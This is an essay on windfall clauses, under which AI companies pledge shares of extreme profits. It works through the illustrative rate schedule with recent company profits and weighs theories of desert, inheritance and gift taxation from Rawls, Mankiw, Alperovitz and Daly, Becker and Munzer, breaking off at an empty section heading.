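# Windfall Clauses for AI Profits: Desert, Gifts and the Taxing of What Is Passed On

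## What a windfall clause is and what counts as a windfall

A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI company to donate a share of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, develops it in detail.

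O'Keefe and colleagues wrote the windfall clause for a scenario in which AI systems do most of the work that people now do for pay, and a few companies, perhaps only one, own the systems. Most of the gains would then go to those companies' shareholders, and inequality would reach a level with no close parallel in history. O'Keefe and colleagues think this scenario is unlikely but plausible enough to prepare for, and they wanted a promise that would cost a company almost nothing unless it happened.

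People often object to proposals to share a fortune by saying that those who made it earned it and may do what they like with it. Philosophers and tax lawyers were arguing over this objection long before anyone expected AI to make money, and much of their argument concerns gifts and inheritance. The objection is most persuasive coming from the person who did the work, and less persuasive coming from a grandchild who did none of it. If AI profits grow as large as some people expect, they will raise both cases, because they will belong first to the companies that earn them and later to people who had no part in earning them.

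### The schedule of rates

A company that signs the clause owes its donation to a distributor, an organisation that spends the money for the public benefit or passes it on. The size of the donation depends on the company's profit (income before income tax) as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer a share to a fixed sum because advanced AI might make the economy much larger, and a profit that looks enormous today might then look modest.

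They offer an illustrative schedule of rates and say that the best one might look quite different. The illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar figures below use world output for 2025, which was $118.35 trillion according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | The same in 2025 dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
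|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | up to $118 billion | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | above $11.8 trillion | 50% | about 47% |

In their example, a company's profit equals 2% of gross world product. The company owes nothing on the slice up to 0.1%. It owes 1% of the slice from 0.1% to 1%, which comes to 0.009% of gross world product, and 20% of the slice from 1% to 2%, which comes to 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of gross world product, or a little over a tenth of the company's profit. At the size of the world economy in 2025, that means a donation of $247 billion from a profit of $2.37 trillion. For a profit of *p* per cent of gross world product, with *p* between 1 and 10, the donation is 0.009 + 0.2(*p* − 1) per cent of gross world product.

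The 1% rate is about the share of pre-tax earnings that a typical company in the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies by revenue, already gives to charity. The 20% rate is just under the American federal corporate tax rate of 21%. The rate jumps sharply when profit reaches 1% of gross world product, but the total donation does not, so a company never ends up richer by earning less. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine a company that would pay the 50% rate. Even with a generous profit margin of 20%, such a company would have to take in at least half of the world's revenue.

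The small payments on profits between 0.1% and 1% give the company practice in paying and the distributor practice in spending while little money is at stake. They also leave a record, which would make it harder for the company to argue in court later that it never took the promise seriously. O'Keefe and colleagues call only profits above 1% a "windfall", and they found no company in history that had earned one.

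### Why a company has to sign early

Signing such a promise costs a company roughly the amount it would have to pay, multiplied by the chance that it will ever have to pay, and discounted because the payment is far off. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars). Under the schedule, the company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion a year. For simplicity, they assume that the company keeps paying this for ever. Discounted at 10% a year, the payments have a present cost of $64.9 billion if the windfall is certain, and $649 million if its chance is 1%. For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences,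 gave about $414 million in the same dollars.

O'Keefe and colleagues discount unconventionally, multiplying by 0.9 for each year where the usual method at a 10% rate would divide by 1.1. Over four decades, this gives an expected cost of $649 million instead of about $1.1 billion. A big technology company could still afford the higher figure. The more serious problem is that the cost rises quickly as the windfall gets closer. If the same company had an even chance of reaching the same profits within ten years, the method O'Keefe and colleagues use would give about $850 billion, and it is hard to picture a board of directors agreeing to give that away for the sake of goodwill.

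So a company has to make the promise while the prospect of windfall profits is remote. In *The Windfall Clause*, a short paper that preceded the report, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) want the clause in force before any single AI company has a serious chance of such profits. In the report they warn that "the clock is ticking". The company begins to benefit on the day it signs. Customers may think better of it, researchers may be readier to work for it, and governments may be slower to tax it heavily or seize its assets. Haste also matters politically, because a company that already has the profits can use them to fight any attempt to share them out.

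By this reasoning, directors should be most willing to sign when they least expect to pay, because they have to look after their shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues accept the odd consequence that a company's signature is some evidence that its directors do not expect a windfall soon.

O'Keefe and colleagues' legal argument mainly concerns Delaware, the legal home of many large American corporations. Courts there defer to directors' business judgment and assess a decision by its expected cost at the time. A promise with a low expected cost and some benefit to the company should survive a shareholder's challenge, much as a grant of stock options does even when the options later turn out to be worth billions. The promise would bind as an ordinary contract if the distributor took on duties in return, and American courts have traditionally favoured promises to charities even when it was doubtful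 that the charity gave anything back. This argument is also strongest early on, because O'Keefe and colleagues leave open the possibility that signing when a windfall is already imminent could breach the directors' duty to shareholders.

### Which companies have passed 0.1%

When the report came out, the only company with profits above 0.1% of gross world product was Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which made about $111 billion in 2018. Apple, the most profitable technology company, made about $60 billion, well below the threshold. On 2025 figures the threshold is $118 billion, and at least three companies central to AI have made more than that.

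The clearest case is the chip designer NVIDIA, which reported $141.45 billion of income before tax for the year to 25 January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), about 0.12% of gross world product. If it had signed a clause with the illustrative rates, it would owe 1% of the excess over $118.35 billion, or roughly $231 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made $132.2 billion after tax in 2025, according to the trade publication Verdict. Microsoft (2026) reported $133.7 billion after tax for the year to June 2026. The schedule counts profit before tax, so both companies probably exceed the threshold by more than these after-tax figures do.

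None of the three is close to a windfall in the report's sense. NVIDIA's hypothetical $231 million is about 0.17% of its pre-tax profit, a smaller share than a typical large American company gives away. But the gap is shrinking. NVIDIA made $59.7 billion and $65.3 billion after tax in the two quarters to 25 October 2026, so half a year's profit now exceeds the line for a whole year. At the later quarter's pace, a full year's profit would be about 0.22% of 2025 world output.

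The case for signing early depends more on how fast profits are growing than on how large they are. NVIDIA's pre-tax profit rose by 68% in its last full financial year. To reach 1% of 2025 world output, it would have to grow more than eightfold, which would take a little over four years at that rate. Few companies keep up such growth for long, and world output will rise in the meantime. Still, directors who signed today could not treat the prospect as lightly as the imaginary directors of 2019, who faced a 1% chance of a windfall forty-one years away. For the largest companies, the period when signing costs little may already be ending.

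O'Keefe and colleagues did not know whether companies would sign a windfall clause, but they could point to some related commitments. Google announced before its stock market listing in 2004 that it would put about 1% of its equity and profits towards its foundation. OpenAI had restructured itself so that its first investors could earn at most a hundred times what they put in. Neither arrangement is a windfall clause, because Google's percentage did not depend on how large its profits became, and OpenAI's cap was based on an investor's original stake rather than the size of the world economy.

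### Two meanings of "windfall"

In ordinary speech, a windfall is a piece of luck. The word first meant fruit blown down by the wind, which the tree's owner could gather without climbing. People now use it for a lottery prize or an unexpected inheritance. The amount hardly matters, so finding a $50 note in an old coat also counts.

O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as income above some substantial fraction of world output, with 1% as the working figure, regardless of how the income came about. In their short 2019 paper, they do mention the cause, but it is close to the opposite of luck. There a windfall is profit that a company could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI. A company might reach such a breakthrough by good fortune, or through twenty years of difficult research that its competitors thought a waste of money.

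The report does not always keep the two meanings apart. O'Keefe and colleagues describe windfall profits as "extreme and unexpectedly large" in one place and mention "fortunate shareholders" in another. One of their historical precedents is a windfall in the everyday sense. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. It mined the uranium but had not invented the use that made the metal so valuable. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined it to avoid drawing attention to how much the company had made.

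Surprise doesn't settle whether a profit is a windfall either. If a novelist expects to sell 2,000 copies and sells two million, most people would still say the novelist earned a good part of the profit.

Calling a profit a windfall in the report's sense doesn't show that it is undeserved. In that sense, any profit above 1% of gross world product is a windfall, even if it was hard-won. The claim that nobody deserves a windfall is plausible only in the everyday sense, which covers profits of any size but implies that the owner did nothing to bring them about. The argument "this profit is a windfall, nobody deserves a windfall, therefore nobody deserves this profit" fails because it uses the word in both senses.

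A defender of the argument could treat size as evidence. The efforts of any group of people, however gifted, seem unlikely to account for a trillion dollars a year, so perhaps the explanation has to include timing, market position and the work of outsiders. That may well be right, but it is a claim about who contributed what, and it needs an argument beyond the word "windfall". NVIDIA's accounts show how little a total reveals. Of its $141.45 billion, NVIDIA attributed $8.9 billion to gains on shares it held in other companies, while most came from selling its products. We can't tell from the figure whether the gains reflect luck, good judgment, or the effect of NVIDIA's own dealings on those companies' prospects.

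Most of O'Keefe and colleagues' reasons for sharing the money, such as helping people whom AI puts out of work, would apply even if the company deserved every dollar, so they do not need the bad argument that the profits are unearned because they are a windfall. But a reader who takes "windfall" to mean "unearned" will think they have settled whether the company deserves the money, which they mostly do not address.

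### Gifts, bequests, sales and the taxes on them

A windfall clause binds a company but doesn't cover what shareholders do with their dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues considered signatories that might sell their AI systems or shift profits to subsidiaries, and they describe the clause as a complement to taxes and pledges that apply to individuals. Companies already pay large sums to shareholders. NVIDIA returned $41.1 billion in the year to January 2026 through dividends and share buybacks. Shareholders can then pass the money on by gift, bequest or sale.

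A gratuitous transfer makes someone else the owner of a thing without requiring anything in return. It is a gift if it takes effect while the giver is alive and a bequest if it takes effect at the giver's death. Suppose that the founder of an AI company owns shares worth $10 million. If she sells them to a pension fund at that price, neither she nor the fund becomes richer. If she gives them to her daughter, the daughter becomes $10 million richer and the founder $10 million poorer. If she sells them to her daughter for $1 million, she has made a gift of the remaining $9 million.

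The pension fund and the daughter are both successors, since each holds the shares after the person who earned them. But the fund paid full value, so the founder still has her fortune in another form. A fair sale transfers only the asset, so the dispute about earning and inheritance is mostly about gifts and bequests, which transfer the wealth itself.

A government can tax such transfers through an estate tax, which applies to the total a person leaves or gives away, or an accessions tax, which applies to the total a person receives in gifts and bequests from all sources over a lifetime. To use invented figures, suppose a widow leaves $12 million. An estate tax of 40% on everything above $5 million comes to $2.8 million, whether she leaves the money to one nephew or divides it among four. Under an accessions tax of 40% on everything above $2 million that a person receives in a lifetime, a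 single nephew who inherits the whole $12 million pays $4 million. Four nephews who inherit $3 million each pay $400,000 each, or $1.6 million in total. If one of the four had already received $2 million from a grandfather, he would have no allowance left and would pay $1.2 million.

Arguments about earning depend on whether the tax falls on the giver or the receiver, because the giver may have worked for the money, while the receiver did not earn it by receiving it. Someone who believes that people may do as they like with what they have earned has an obvious objection to an estate tax, but a less obvious one to a tax on a nephew who inherits.

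In these plain forms, though, neither tax depends on where the giver got the money. Suppose the founder leaves a billion dollars to her daughter, and thirty years later the daughter leaves the same billion to her son. If rates stay constant and there are no other gifts, either tax would take the same amount from both transfers. Yet the founder created the fortune, or at least helped create it, while the daughter is passing on something she was given. Can claims about earning justify a limit on what people pass on, and if so, should the limit apply to the founder's transfer or the daughter's?

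## What it means to deserve a profit, and who could deserve an AI company's

When people say that a founder deserves a fortune, they connect a person, a reward and a reason. Philosophers usually write this as "S deserves M in virtue of B", meaning that some person (S) deserves a reward (M) for a particular reason, called the basis (B). For example, a student deserves a high mark because she wrote a good paper. The formula goes back to Joel Feinberg, whose *Doing and Deserving* (1970) shaped most later work. *Desert Is a Dyadic Relation* (Napoletano 2022) objects that desert connects only the subject and the reward, and that the basis explains why the connection holds. On either view, a claim to deserve a profit needs a basis.

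Feinberg held that whatever makes a person deserve something must be a fact about that person. Philosophers also broadly agree that people can't deserve a treatment just because it would have good consequences. Hanging an innocent man might deter murderers, but he wouldn't deserve to hang. The same reasoning applies to a common defence of large AI profits, that companies would not build useful systems without the prospect of keeping the money. If that is true, it is a reason to let them keep it whether or not their owners deserve it.

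According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, most theorists think that what people deserve depends only on the past and present. If so, nobody yet deserves the profits of 2060, and a company that signs a windfall clause while a windfall is remote gives up money it does not yet deserve.

### Desert, entitlement and legitimate expectations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a rich grandfather with two grandchildren. One is rich and vicious, and never treated him with respect. The other is poor, kind and attentive. He leaves everything to the vicious one, who is entitled to the fortune because the grandfather owned it and made a valid will. The kind grandchild isn't entitled to any of it, but may deserve some.

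The story could also include a carer. A law promises a fixed payment from the estate to anyone who nurses an old person at home for two years, and the carer did so for the money, without much warmth. The carer has what the philosopher John Rawls called a legitimate expectation, which people acquire by doing what the public rules of a just society encourage them to do. The carer need not be a good person, or even a good nurse, to have one.

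Many writers would call the carer's claim an entitlement too, since it also rests on a rule. But the carer's claim depends on which rules were in force and whether they were just, while the heir's depends on the history of the property. *Legitimate expectations* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge reference work on Rawls, explains that Rawls rejected the common belief that justice means giving people what they morally deserve, if we are supposed to know what that is before we have any principles of justice.

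These differences affect how a developer could object to a tax. Suppose a just government announces a higher rate on enormous profits ten years before anyone earns them. The developer never had a legitimate expectation of paying less. It might still object, following Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, that it got the money through free exchanges. Or it might object that it deserves the money, in which case it has to say what it did to deserve it.

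### Effort, contribution, risk and sacrifice

Suppose that a laboratory in Boston and another in Leeds work independently and equally hard for five years on the same medical AI system. Boston finishes in March and Leeds in June. The system is worth $10 billion a year to its users. Boston gets a twenty-year patent and charges users half of what the system is worth to them, so it collects $100 billion, while Leeds gets nothing.

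If effort is the basis, the two laboratories deserve the same, and the $100 billion reflects only timing. But effort alone doesn't seem to be enough, because few people think that someone who works hard at something pointless deserves a fortune. Rawls thought that people don't deserve their native talents or the families they grow up in, and that even their willingness to make an effort depends a good deal on these. On a common reading of Rawls, this leaves little or nothing that anyone deserves. That may help the case for sharing out AI profits, but the same argument equally undermines the claims of writers, nurses and taxpayers who say they deserve a part.

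Boston's claim based on contribution is weaker than it seems, because without Boston the world would have had the system from Leeds three months later. If a system is worth *b* a year and the nearest rival is *t* years behind, the winner has added *b* × *t*, which here is $2.5 billion. Boston collects $100 billion, forty times that. If no rival had been close, Boston's contribution would have covered most of what it collects.

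Contributions are also hard to divide among people who work together. Imagine an engineer on a $600,000 salary who finds a cheaper way to train models and saves her employer $1 billion. The saving wouldn't have happened without her, so by the test just applied to Boston she contributed all of it. But she also needed the company's data centre, so the data centre's owners contributed all of it too. Together they have claims to $2 billion, twice what was saved. Her contract settles what she is entitled to, and it may be fair, since she took a steady wage and left the risk to others, but it doesn't show that the shareholders contributed the other $999.4 million.

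The philosopher Michael Boylan compares two people working on jigsaw puzzles. One receives a puzzle that is 80% complete and finishes it. The other starts from nothing, completes 80% and stops. People tend to credit the finisher, who did a quarter as much. Publicly funded researchers have often been in the second person's position. Alperovitz and Daly, in *The Undeserving Rich*, a *Dollars & Sense* article, point out that the internet began in the 1960s as ARPANET, an American defence project, and that private companies showed little interest in computer networks until the 1980s or later.

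It is less clear who deserves a reward for such research. The researchers, like the engineer, drew salaries. Taxpayers put up the money and bore the risk of failure, as investors do, but they had no choice. Some philosophers think people can earn a return from others only by doing more than their duty, and paying tax is a duty. The public's case may be better put as a claim by the state, which chose to fund the work and could have asked for a share in the results.

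The writers whose text trained a language model also contributed. One reason *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives for sharing AI profits widely is that it would acknowledge the labour and creativity behind the systems, including training data "produced through centuries of human effort". But a model trained without one novelist's books would work about as well, while without any of the writing there would be no model. A novelist's contribution is therefore close to nothing if we measure it alone, and much larger if we measure all the writers' contributions together and divide the total among them. Many of the writers are also dead. Paying the living public for their work might be a good idea, but it would not give these writers what they deserve.

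Investors usually defend their profits by appealing to risk. Suppose two people do the same research, find the same odds, and each put $1 million into a different AI company in 2015. One company fails, while the other investor's stake grows to $500 million. Both took the same risk, so if taking risk is what makes someone deserve a profit, they deserve the same amount. The lucky investor can rightly say that a gamble is pointless unless the winner keeps the winnings, but this shows that the winner is entitled to the money under the terms of the bet, not that they deserve it. Risk might still justify some reward. If the chance of success was one in ten, a $10 million payout would have made the bet fair, and investors might reasonably ask for more for putting up with the worry. If the chance was one in five hundred, a $500 million payout was only just enough to make the bet fair.

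On the basis of sacrifice, the last of the usual candidates, a founder who lived on savings for six years would deserve more than one who drew a comfortable salary. Writers who lose their income to a model trained on their books also seem to qualify, but their case is closer to that of restaurant customers who fall ill from spoiled food, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The customers deserve compensation even though they did nothing to earn it. Some philosophers would say that the restaurant owes them compensation as a matter of justice but that, strictly speaking, they don't deserve it. Either way, the amount depends on how much the customers lost. A writer with a claim of this kind would have it even if the AI company never made a profit.

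### Whether a company can deserve anything

So far the two laboratories have stood in for the people inside them. In ordinary speech, almost anything can deserve something. We say that a beautiful old city deserves to be preserved and that a mountain deserves its reputation. Philosophers who tie desert to responsibility think that much of this is loose talk, and that the claim about the city means only that preserving it would be good.

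A company has a better claim to deserve a profit than an inanimate thing like a mountain does, because it can make plans, keep promises and take the blame. But its staff and owners change. Suppose a team solves a hard problem in 2023 and the profits arrive in 2029. By then half the team has left, and a pension fund has bought a tenth of the shares. If the company itself deserves the profit and gets it, the pension fund receives a tenth and the engineers who left receive nothing unless they kept shares. The fund may be perfectly entitled to its tenth because it paid full price for the shares, but it did none of the work.

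"The company deserves its profit" is therefore best read as shorthand for claims about what people deserve, and each claim needs its own basis. A lawyer may have to treat the company as a single owner, but that is a question of entitlement rather than desert.

The same caution applies to "society". Critics of large fortunes often say that society deserves a share because it did most of the work. In the conference paper *Unjust Deserts?*, Bunyard asks whether society can deserve anything at all. Anyone who argues that a company can't deserve a profit because its present shareholders didn't produce it should hesitate to say that a society can, since most of its present members didn't produce it either.

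### The argument from inherited knowledge

Gar Alperovitz, a political economist, and Lew Daly, a researcher at the policy institute Demos, make the fullest case that society does most of the work. Alperovitz and Daly, in *Unjust Deserts*, a book from the late 2000s, conclude that most wealth should go back to society. Their argument, which their magazine article summarises, has roughly these steps:

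1. Most of what a rich economy produces today comes from knowledge that built up over generations.
2. Nobody alive created more than a sliver of that knowledge.
3. People deserve income only in proportion to what they contribute.
4. So individuals, including very successful ones, deserve only a small part of what they now receive.
5. The knowledge is a common inheritance, so the wealth it produces should benefit everyone.

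Alperovitz and Daly support the first step with estimates that an hour's work in the United States produces about fifteen times as much as in 1870, though people work no harder and are no smarter. They also cite the economist Robert Solow, who in 1957 attributed nearly 90% of productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 to "technical change in the broadest sense". They support the second step with cases of simultaneous discovery. Elisha Gray and Antonio Meucci each developed a telephone at about the same time as Alexander Graham Bell or earlier, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both discovered natural selection. When enough groundwork exists, someone will soon take the next step, and the credit goes to whoever gets public attention first.

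Solow's figure is weaker support than it looks. He split the growth in output per hour into a part due to extra capital and a remainder:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + remainder.

The remainder is whatever growth capital doesn't explain, so it includes better schooling, better management and measurement errors as well as inherited science. It is also a share of growth over forty years, so it doesn't measure what share of one person's income in one year came from the past.

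A more basic objection is that a shared inheritance can't by itself explain why one living person earns more than another. Everyone in Boston and Leeds inherits calculus, for example. That explains why two engineers there are both richer than their great-grandparents, but not why one earns twice as much as the other.

Alperovitz and Daly have two answers. First, access to the inheritance is unequal, as the investor Warren Buffett concedes when he asks how much money he would have if he had been born in Bangladesh. Second, inherited knowledge enlarges the differences between people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one worker in 1870 produced 1 unit an hour and a slightly better one produced 1.1. If inherited knowledge makes both fifteen times as productive, the gap grows from 0.1 to 1.5. The better worker is responsible for being 10% better, but not obviously for the gap being fifteen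 times as wide. This second answer may be the best form of the argument when the reward is an AI windfall, because a small lead may bring an enormous reward in an industry where one system can serve a billion people.

The fifth step is the weakest. If no living person made the knowledge, then no living person deserves what it produces, and neither does the public as a whole. Alperovitz and Daly themselves call the knowledge a gift of the past. It may be good to share a gift equally, but that would be because equal sharing is fair or because no one has a better claim, not because the public earned it. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, rejects their redistributive conclusion and objects that they apply the concept of justice where it doesn't belong. The School of Cooperative Individualism's *Review of the Book* is friendlier. It finds their description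 of the injustice eloquent but says economists still have to work out how much unearned income shared knowledge produces, and where.

A developer could also accept the first four steps and keep the money. Showing that people don't deserve what they have removes one reason for letting them keep it. They may still be entitled to it, as the vicious grandchild is.

### Pay in proportion to contribution

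The economist Gregory Mankiw starts from the same third step and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His *Spreading the Wealth Around* (2010) proposes the Just Deserts Theory, by which people who contribute more to society deserve a higher income. In a perfectly competitive market, employers pay each worker the value of his or her marginal product, which is the output that would be lost if that worker left and nothing else changed. Capital also earns the value of its marginal product. Mankiw suggests that people get what they deserve under these idealised conditions.

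His theory allows quite a lot of tax. People who harm bystanders should pay for the harm, because they take more than they contribute. Those who benefit most from courts, police and basic research should pay the most towards them. The theory even allows taxes to help the poor, since many people want less poverty but each would prefer someone else to pay for it.

Mankiw (2013), in *Defending the One Percent*, imagines a society in which everyone earns the same until an entrepreneur invents something that everyone wants to buy for $100. Each buyer is better off, and the entrepreneur becomes far richer than anyone else. Mankiw thinks it would be unjust to tax such a person at 75% or 91%, even if the tax did nothing to discourage work. He grants that the rich rely on roads, laws and publicly funded inventions like the internet, and that the average value of these things is very high. But he thinks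 we should value them at the margin, as we value other inputs, and he doubts that the rich underpay for them. In 2009 the richest 1% of Americans paid 28.9% of their income in federal taxes.

Neither essay mentions Alperovitz and Daly, but the point about margins applies to their argument. Nobody proposes to take the calculus away from an AI company, so the total value of having it may be the wrong measure of its contribution. Alperovitz and Daly could reply that market price can't be the right measure for knowledge either. Anyone can use the calculus for free, because one more user takes nothing from the others, so by that measure it contributes nothing to a language model. Mankiw's remedy is a subsidy for basic research, which would reward today's researchers.

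The model of a competitive market also doesn't describe a windfall well. In the textbook case, rivals keep entering until prices cover only costs and a normal return on investment, so there is no extra profit for anyone to deserve. If a normal return is 10%, a profit of 1% of gross world product, about $1.18 trillion, would be normal only for a company with $11.8 trillion invested in it. AI models also cost a lot to train but little to run for one more customer. A company must charge more than the cost of serving that customer to recover the cost of training, so the conditions for Mankiw's result don't hold. They don't hold in his own story either, because the entrepreneur in it is the only seller.

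Mankiw could answer that the entrepreneur still takes no more than the product is worth, since every buyer prefers it to the $100. That is a good answer if nobody else would have invented the product. But if a rival was three months behind, as Leeds was behind Boston, buyers would soon have had the product anyway, perhaps for less.

Other critics doubt that top earners' pay reflects their contribution. *How can one defend the 1 percent*, from the French economic research institute OFCE, denies that the market can measure the highest earners' social contribution. *Just Deserts?*, an essay on American earnings, disputes the economic theory behind Mankiw's argument and points to bargaining power. Solow also replied to Mankiw, distinguishing deserving something from happening to get it in a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*.

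### How much, and in what form

Baumann (2014), in *Defending the One Percent?*, a reply to Mankiw's essay of nearly the same name, argues that even if everyone agreed that desert depends on contribution, we would still need to decide which contributions matter (for instance, how to weigh new jobs against pollution), measure them, and find a rule for converting them into dollars. Baumann finds no such rule in Mankiw and calls this the problem of the missing desert function. He compares a registered nurse in the United States, who earned $66,530 on average in 2009, with a member of the top 1%, who averaged $1,219,700. The nurse may deserve less, but showing that she deserves only one-eighteenth as much would require a rule that nobody has.

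Mankiw in effect treats the dollar value of a contribution as the amount deserved. The reward is then only as justified as the market's valuation, which depends on matters that have little to do with the person. If Leeds had finished in April instead of June, Boston would have added a third as much to the world, through no fault or merit of its own.

The philosopher Lawrence Becker offers a different limit in *Deserving to Own Intellectual Property* (1993), which asks whether people who do original intellectual work deserve to own what they produce. He thinks the case for them is especially strong. A large part of the explanation for *Don Giovanni* begins with Mozart, whereas the explanation for a copied manuscript goes back through the copyist to somebody else. Becker considers three reasons why original work might deserve property rights: it is excellent and so merits public admiration,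 it benefits the public and so calls for something in return, or the author has come to depend on it for a sense of identity that society encouraged.

All three give property what Becker calls "equivocal" support, because other rewards might do as well. The public can show its admiration for an inventor by awarding her a medal or naming the invention after her. The argument from benefit comes closest to requiring ownership, because the return must be something the author would accept as good. But the return must also be proportional, and Becker measures proportion by sacrifice, so the public should not give up more than the author did. A child doesn't owe a luxury car to an adult who gave her a bicycle at little cost, even if the bicycle transformed her life.

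Suppose the developer with the $2.37 trillion profit in the earlier example spent $50 billion on its system and had a one-in-ten chance of success. Ten such ventures would cost $500 billion, so a reward of $500 billion would repay the winner for both the expense and the risk. After its donation under the illustrative windfall clause, the developer would still have $2.12 trillion from a single year, more than four times that reward. If sacrifice limits what the developer deserves, it could make the whole donation and still have far more than it deserves.

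Mankiw would reject the limit. A mathematician who has a brilliant idea in an afternoon sacrifices almost nothing, yet many people would think she deserves a lot for the idea. Buyers who gladly pay $100 for a product aren't sacrificing anything overall either. Becker would have to answer that property rights also bind people who never agreed to buy, such as the researchers in Leeds, who may no longer use their own invention.

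In Becker's treatment of independent inventors, desert also conflicts with other grounds for property. If two people have the same idea without copying, and one deserves ownership because of original work, so does the other, regardless of who was first. Becker concludes that anyone who can prove independent invention should get a share of the rights, even after someone else has a patent. An economist might object that investors will put less money into research if the first inventor may have to share the rights with everyone who later invents the same thing. An economist could also argue for weaker rights than desert supports, because copying an idea costs almost nothing and ownership makes it artificially scarce. Becker doesn't say which consideration should prevail, but he thinks that policy has to weigh all of them and that a law that ignored desert altogether would leave out part of justice.

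A developer may still deserve something. Alperovitz and Daly allow that Buffett may deserve more than another person working in the same circumstances. But it is hard to say how much a developer deserves, and the market could pay many times more for a successful AI system than effort, risk or a three-month lead would justify.

Even if people agreed on how much profit the developer deserves, they would still have to decide what it may do with the money. Ownership is a bundle of separate rights, including the rights to use a thing, earn income from it, sell it, give it away and leave it by will. Becker calculated, half-seriously, that such rights could combine into 4,080 varieties of ownership. Someone could, for example, deserve a lifelong income from an invention without deserving the right to leave it to a child.

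## Munzer's argument from labour to a power to give

Stephen Munzer, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks people can deserve property by working for it, but what they deserve may fall short of full ownership. His *A Theory of Property* (1990) defends some private property rights and attacks how unequally societies distribute property. It has one chapter on labour and another on gifts and bequests.

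### The labour theory and its revision

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it. Nozick rejected the idea of mixing but kept the idea that people own their labour, and so own whatever it produces. Neither relied on the claim that workers deserve what they own. Munzer (1991) makes that claim central to his argument in *The Acquisition of Property Rights*.

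Munzer thinks a worker normally deserves something for their work only if it yields a good product or service, usually one that people need or want, and they produce it with a suitable intention. He admits that it is hard to say which intentions are suitable. For example, a medical researcher may set out to cure cancer and find a cure for diabetes instead. A gardener may grow splendid roses only to make the neighbours envious, but perhaps he still deserves to own them.

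Munzer (1990) builds the theory in two stages in chapter 10, *Labor and desert*. The initial version rests on strong assumptions. Those for a state of nature, where there is no government and people acquire things that nobody owns, concern the conditions people live in (such as how many unowned things remain and how good they are), the situation in which they work, and the effects of the work on their bodies and minds.

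Suppose a woman carves a canoe from driftwood on a beach strewn with it. Plenty of wood is left, she had no help, and the carving was hard. If she deserves anything for the work, she surely deserves the canoe. Then a man who spent the week asleep under a tree says she may keep it only if she does something for him. Munzer thinks such a demand is "at least distantly akin to extortion". He concludes that people who could work but choose not to have no general entitlement to benefit from the work of others. But some people do have special entitlements. Young children should benefit from their parents' work, and adults who can't work should benefit from the work of those who can.

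An AI laboratory is unlike that beach. Hundreds of people work there together, using machines and data that already belong to someone. So Munzer replaces the strong assumptions with realistic ones. In the revised theory, which he also calls the labour-desert principle, work can still make people deserve property, but with many qualifications. These concern other people's rights and the worker's duties to them, how the worker acquired the thing, later changes, transfer, general scarcity, and the social nature of modern work. For instance, he thinks everyone should have a right to the necessities of life. If a drought left the canoe builder owning the island's only spring, she couldn't let her neighbours die of thirst.

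The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected in *The Right to Private Property* (1988) that principles of this sort let one person's act of acquisition impose duties on millions of others, who may have to risk their survival to respect them. Munzer replies that only an unqualified principle has this result, and that an unqualified principle isn't worth considering. He agrees that nobody should choose qualifications "cafeteria style", but doesn't think every qualification must come from the same moral source as the principle. A limit on what a founder may pass on could therefore be a sound qualification even if the reason for it had nothing to do with labour.

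### Why labour ranks below two other principles

Munzer justifies property by three principles: desert, utility and efficiency, and justice and equality. In Munzer's view, the last two "bear more importantly" on property than desert does. The principle of utility and efficiency favours property rules that make people better off and waste less. The principle of justice and equality allows unequal holdings if everyone has a minimum amount of property and the inequalities do not undermine a fully human life in society (Munzer, 1990, *Justice and equality*).

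Munzer treats desert as one part of justice and leaves the rest to the principle of justice and equality. Desert's low rank makes sense because property rules also bind people who have done no labour. A three-year-old and a man too ill to work have to respect other people's property like everyone else, but a principle of desert by labour offers them very little.

The principles can also conflict. Munzer (1990), in *Conflict and resolution*, imagines a planner who surveys all the incomes in a state and finds that most fit the three principles. She sees little reason to disturb income from sources such as investment, but finds that many executives in manufacturing receive much more than labour or efficiency can justify, because the labour market is imperfect. An owner of AI shares could cite her view of investment income, but her point about imperfect markets is less favourable to them, since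 a company that earned 1% of world output would probably have few serious rivals. Munzer says that the labour-desert principle mainly supports protecting workers' interests inside companies, and that it does not justify wide gaps in income and wealth.

In *Book Notes*, a review of Munzer's book, Burkhart (1992) objects that when the principles conflict, the outcome can often depend on personal preference. Munzer relies on people's considered moral judgments, and he claims only that his theory rules out choices based on bias, prejudice, class or bad information. Ruling those out is useful, but it leaves the hardest cases open. Suppose a founder deserves to be able to give $1 billion to her son, while justice and equality favour spending the money on clinics. Munzer's ranking favours the clinics, but it doesn't determine how much of the billion they should get.

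### The niece and her aunt

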